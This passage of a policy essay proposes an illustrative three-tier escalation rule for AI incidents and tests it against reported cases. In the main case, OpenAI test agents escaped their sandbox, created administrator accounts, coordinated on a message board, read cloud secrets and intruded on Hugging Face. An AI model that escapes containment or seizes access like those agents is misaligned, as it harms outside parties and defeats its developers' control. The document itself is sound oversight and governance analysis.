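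The last design treats every harm as an event with a beginning and an end. But some harms are ongoing. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A rule based on events would either always be in force for a harm like this or never apply. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal rate and acting when it changes. If an alert required a one-fifth increase, a threshold invented here for illustration, it would come at 0.084%, or about 600,000 people. The drawbacks are that the first 500,000 become the accepted norm and that developers hold the data needed to calculate the rate.

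The Hugging Face intrusion happened after this work, but it would probably have met the third criterion for escalation because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* covers the criteria but not who would apply them or how quickly.

### Where people disagree

The argument over who should declare an alert level is partly about whether outsiders can see enough. The Hugging Face intrusion supports both sides. Hugging Face noticed the attack days before OpenAI knew about it, so outsiders can detect harm that reaches them. But only OpenAI could have seen the six weeks of warning signs before that. Some campaigns leave no trace with developers. Gomez and Machado note that only intelligence agencies and investigative journalists detected some state-run influence operations. Outsiders could see much more if the law gave them access, so the disagreement is more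 about what companies should have to show than about what is possible.

The fear that governments would abuse a shutdown power is harder to settle. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Rejecting a statute would leave that power in place, so after June 2026 it is wrong to compare a new law with a world in which the government has no such power, as people who fear abuse often do. A badly written statute could still make abuse easier, so the limits it places on the power matter more than whether the statute exists.

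People also disagree about whether AI criteria can be as objective as instrument readings. For some hazards they already are. Whether an agent has reached the internet from a sealed sandbox is a yes-or-no question, and OpenAI's responders could count the 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. Research acceleration can't be measured as directly, and estimates at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumptions. One declarer cannot suit both kinds of criteria, because an engineer on duty can act on a sandbox breach, but somebody has to weigh the estimates of research speed.

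### An illustrative rule

The three-tier rule below is the author's own illustration, and no government or company has adopted or tested it. It would apply only to developers of the most capable models, because small firms could not keep a safety officer on duty day and night.

| | Tier 1: pause | Tier 2: contain | Tier 3: emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it starts | Developer pauses the affected run and keeps the logs | Developer stops similar runs, tells the regulator and anyone affected, and gives evaluators the evidence | Regulator restricts the model and warns other governments |
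| Declarer | Developer's duty safety officer | Developer's head of safety | Head of the national regulator |
| Deputy | Duty security engineer | Duty safety officer | Regulator's duty official |
| Criteria for incidents | An AI system leaves its permitted environment or gains access that nobody gave it | It takes administrator control, reaches outside systems, or repeats a Tier 1 event within 60 days | It is harming outsiders, or its weights are loose, and the developer can't show that it has regained control |
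| Criteria for research pace | Best estimate reaches 1.5 times an agreed baseline | At least a 25% chance that the pace has doubled | At least a 50% chance of doubling within six months, with promised safeguards not ready |
| Starting event | An alert or staff report reaches the duty desk | The evidence is available to the developer's staff | A report from the developer, an evaluator or a victim reaches the regulator |
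| Time limit | 30 minutes; 7 days for research pace | 4 hours; 7 days for research pace | 24 hours; 30 days for research pace |
| If nobody decides | The tier takes effect | The tier takes effect | Tier 2 stays in force, and the regulator must explain itself to the legislature |
| Expiry | 3 days; 90 for research pace | 14 days; 90 for research pace | 14 days; 90 for research pace |
| Who may stand it down | Duty officer and a security engineer together | Head of safety, if an embedded evaluator agrees within 2 days | Regulator, after an expert panel advises within 2 days |

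When the concern is a fast pace of research, there is no single run to pause, so the lower tiers would work differently. At Tier 1, the estimates would go to the embedded evaluators. At Tier 2, they would go to the regulator, and the developer would have to publish the range. The regulator could slow the research only at Tier 3.

In the lower tiers, a pause can safely take effect if the declarer doesn't respond, because an unnecessary pause only wastes some computing. To prevent it, the declarer has to rule out in writing that the criterion has been met before the time runs out. The default changes at the top tier because a national restriction that took effect because an official was asleep could cut off millions of people. The regulator would approve the criteria and the baseline, and a developer could not change either just before an assessment.

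#### The rule and the July intrusion

The rule would have called for a pause on 27 June, within half an hour of the alert and two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff could not have dismissed the alert as false, because their own inquiry confirmed it. If the team that noticed the message board in late May had reported it, the June alert would also have counted as a repeat within 60 days and triggered Tier 2.

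Tier 2 would have been due by 23:50 on 5 July, four hours after responders opened the incident. OpenAI responded seriously that day, taking the service offline, withdrawing the agents' login details and rebuilding the system. It restarted the tests on 7 July. Under the rule, it would have needed an evaluator's agreement first. The evaluator might have asked how the agents had been coordinating, but might also have approved the restart after looking at the repairs.

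On 19 July the pause would have been due at 12:33, five hours before OpenAI began stopping the tests. In those hours the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems and took control of an underlying server. The alert did not identify the test responsible, and staff made that connection only later. To meet the 30-minute limit without knowing which test to pause, the duty officer would need the authority and the software to stop every run that might be the cause.

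Tier 3 would have added little. Hugging Face could have reported the attack to a regulator, which could have asked each developer to search its logs. Those searches might have identified OpenAI's agents a few days sooner, but the intrusion had ended on 13 July, and nobody can restrict a model before identifying it. The rule would also have failed in May if the team that saw the messages had thought them merely odd and told nobody, much as the crew at Oyster Creek never consulted their table.

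A rule written after the intrusion is unlikely to do badly when tested on it, so a fair test would need an incident that the rule's author had not read about.

#### The rule and research acceleration

In July, Anthropic's central estimate was that its research was moving at just under twice the earlier pace. Tier 1 would therefore have been due by July at the latest. Tier 2 would have followed quickly, because an estimate so close to two leaves well over a 25% chance that the true figure is above two, even though the company thought its estimate was probably too high. If the time limit were counted only from the 14 August report, it would have run out on 21 August, 81 days before Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold.

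The argument over 1.97 would have mattered much less, because a criterion based on probability has no sharp cutoff at two. Declaring at 25% also makes sense when the only consequence is that more people see the numbers. But some of the argument would shift to the baseline, because a developer's own past record and an estimate of its progress without AI can give different answers. The regulator would have to choose one and keep to it.

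Tier 3 is the weakest part of the rule here. Its criterion depends on whether safeguards are ready, and there is no agreed measure of that. The regulator would rely heavily on evidence from the company it was about to slow down. If the regulator acted, developers in other countries could carry on, and the 90 days might end with the danger unchanged and a foreign developer in the lead. Under the rule, more people would have had the evidence by August, but the rule can't determine how they should respond to it.

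#### How the rule handles a false alarm

Suppose a monitor reports at 02:10 that a test agent has reached the internet. The duty officer can't find out why, and the run pauses at 02:40. At 05:00 an engineer arrives and explains that a colleague approved the connection the day before but forgot to record it. The duty officer and a security engineer stand the tier down, and the run resumes at 05:15. The log lists the declaration as justified, with a harmless cause, and nobody has to apologise for it. The engineers add the missing record so the same alarm doesn't sound the next night.

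If a developer pauses 40 runs in three months at $50,000 each, it spends $2 million. If two of the pauses catch real problems, the spending is worthwhile if those two prevent an average of more than $1 million of harm each. Publishing these totals would let outsiders see whether false alarms were becoming a nuisance. To check for missed problems as well, evaluators could re-rate a random sample of the alerts that staff dismissed, without knowing what happened next.

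A false alarm at Tier 3 is much more serious, because customers lose a service they have paid for. The restriction would end after 14 days unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons. The panel would then review the decision on the evidence available when it was made, and consider whether a milder step would have been enough. The panel would not fault a regulator for acting reasonably on a frightening report, but a regulator would have to publicly defend shutting down a model because of a telephone call.
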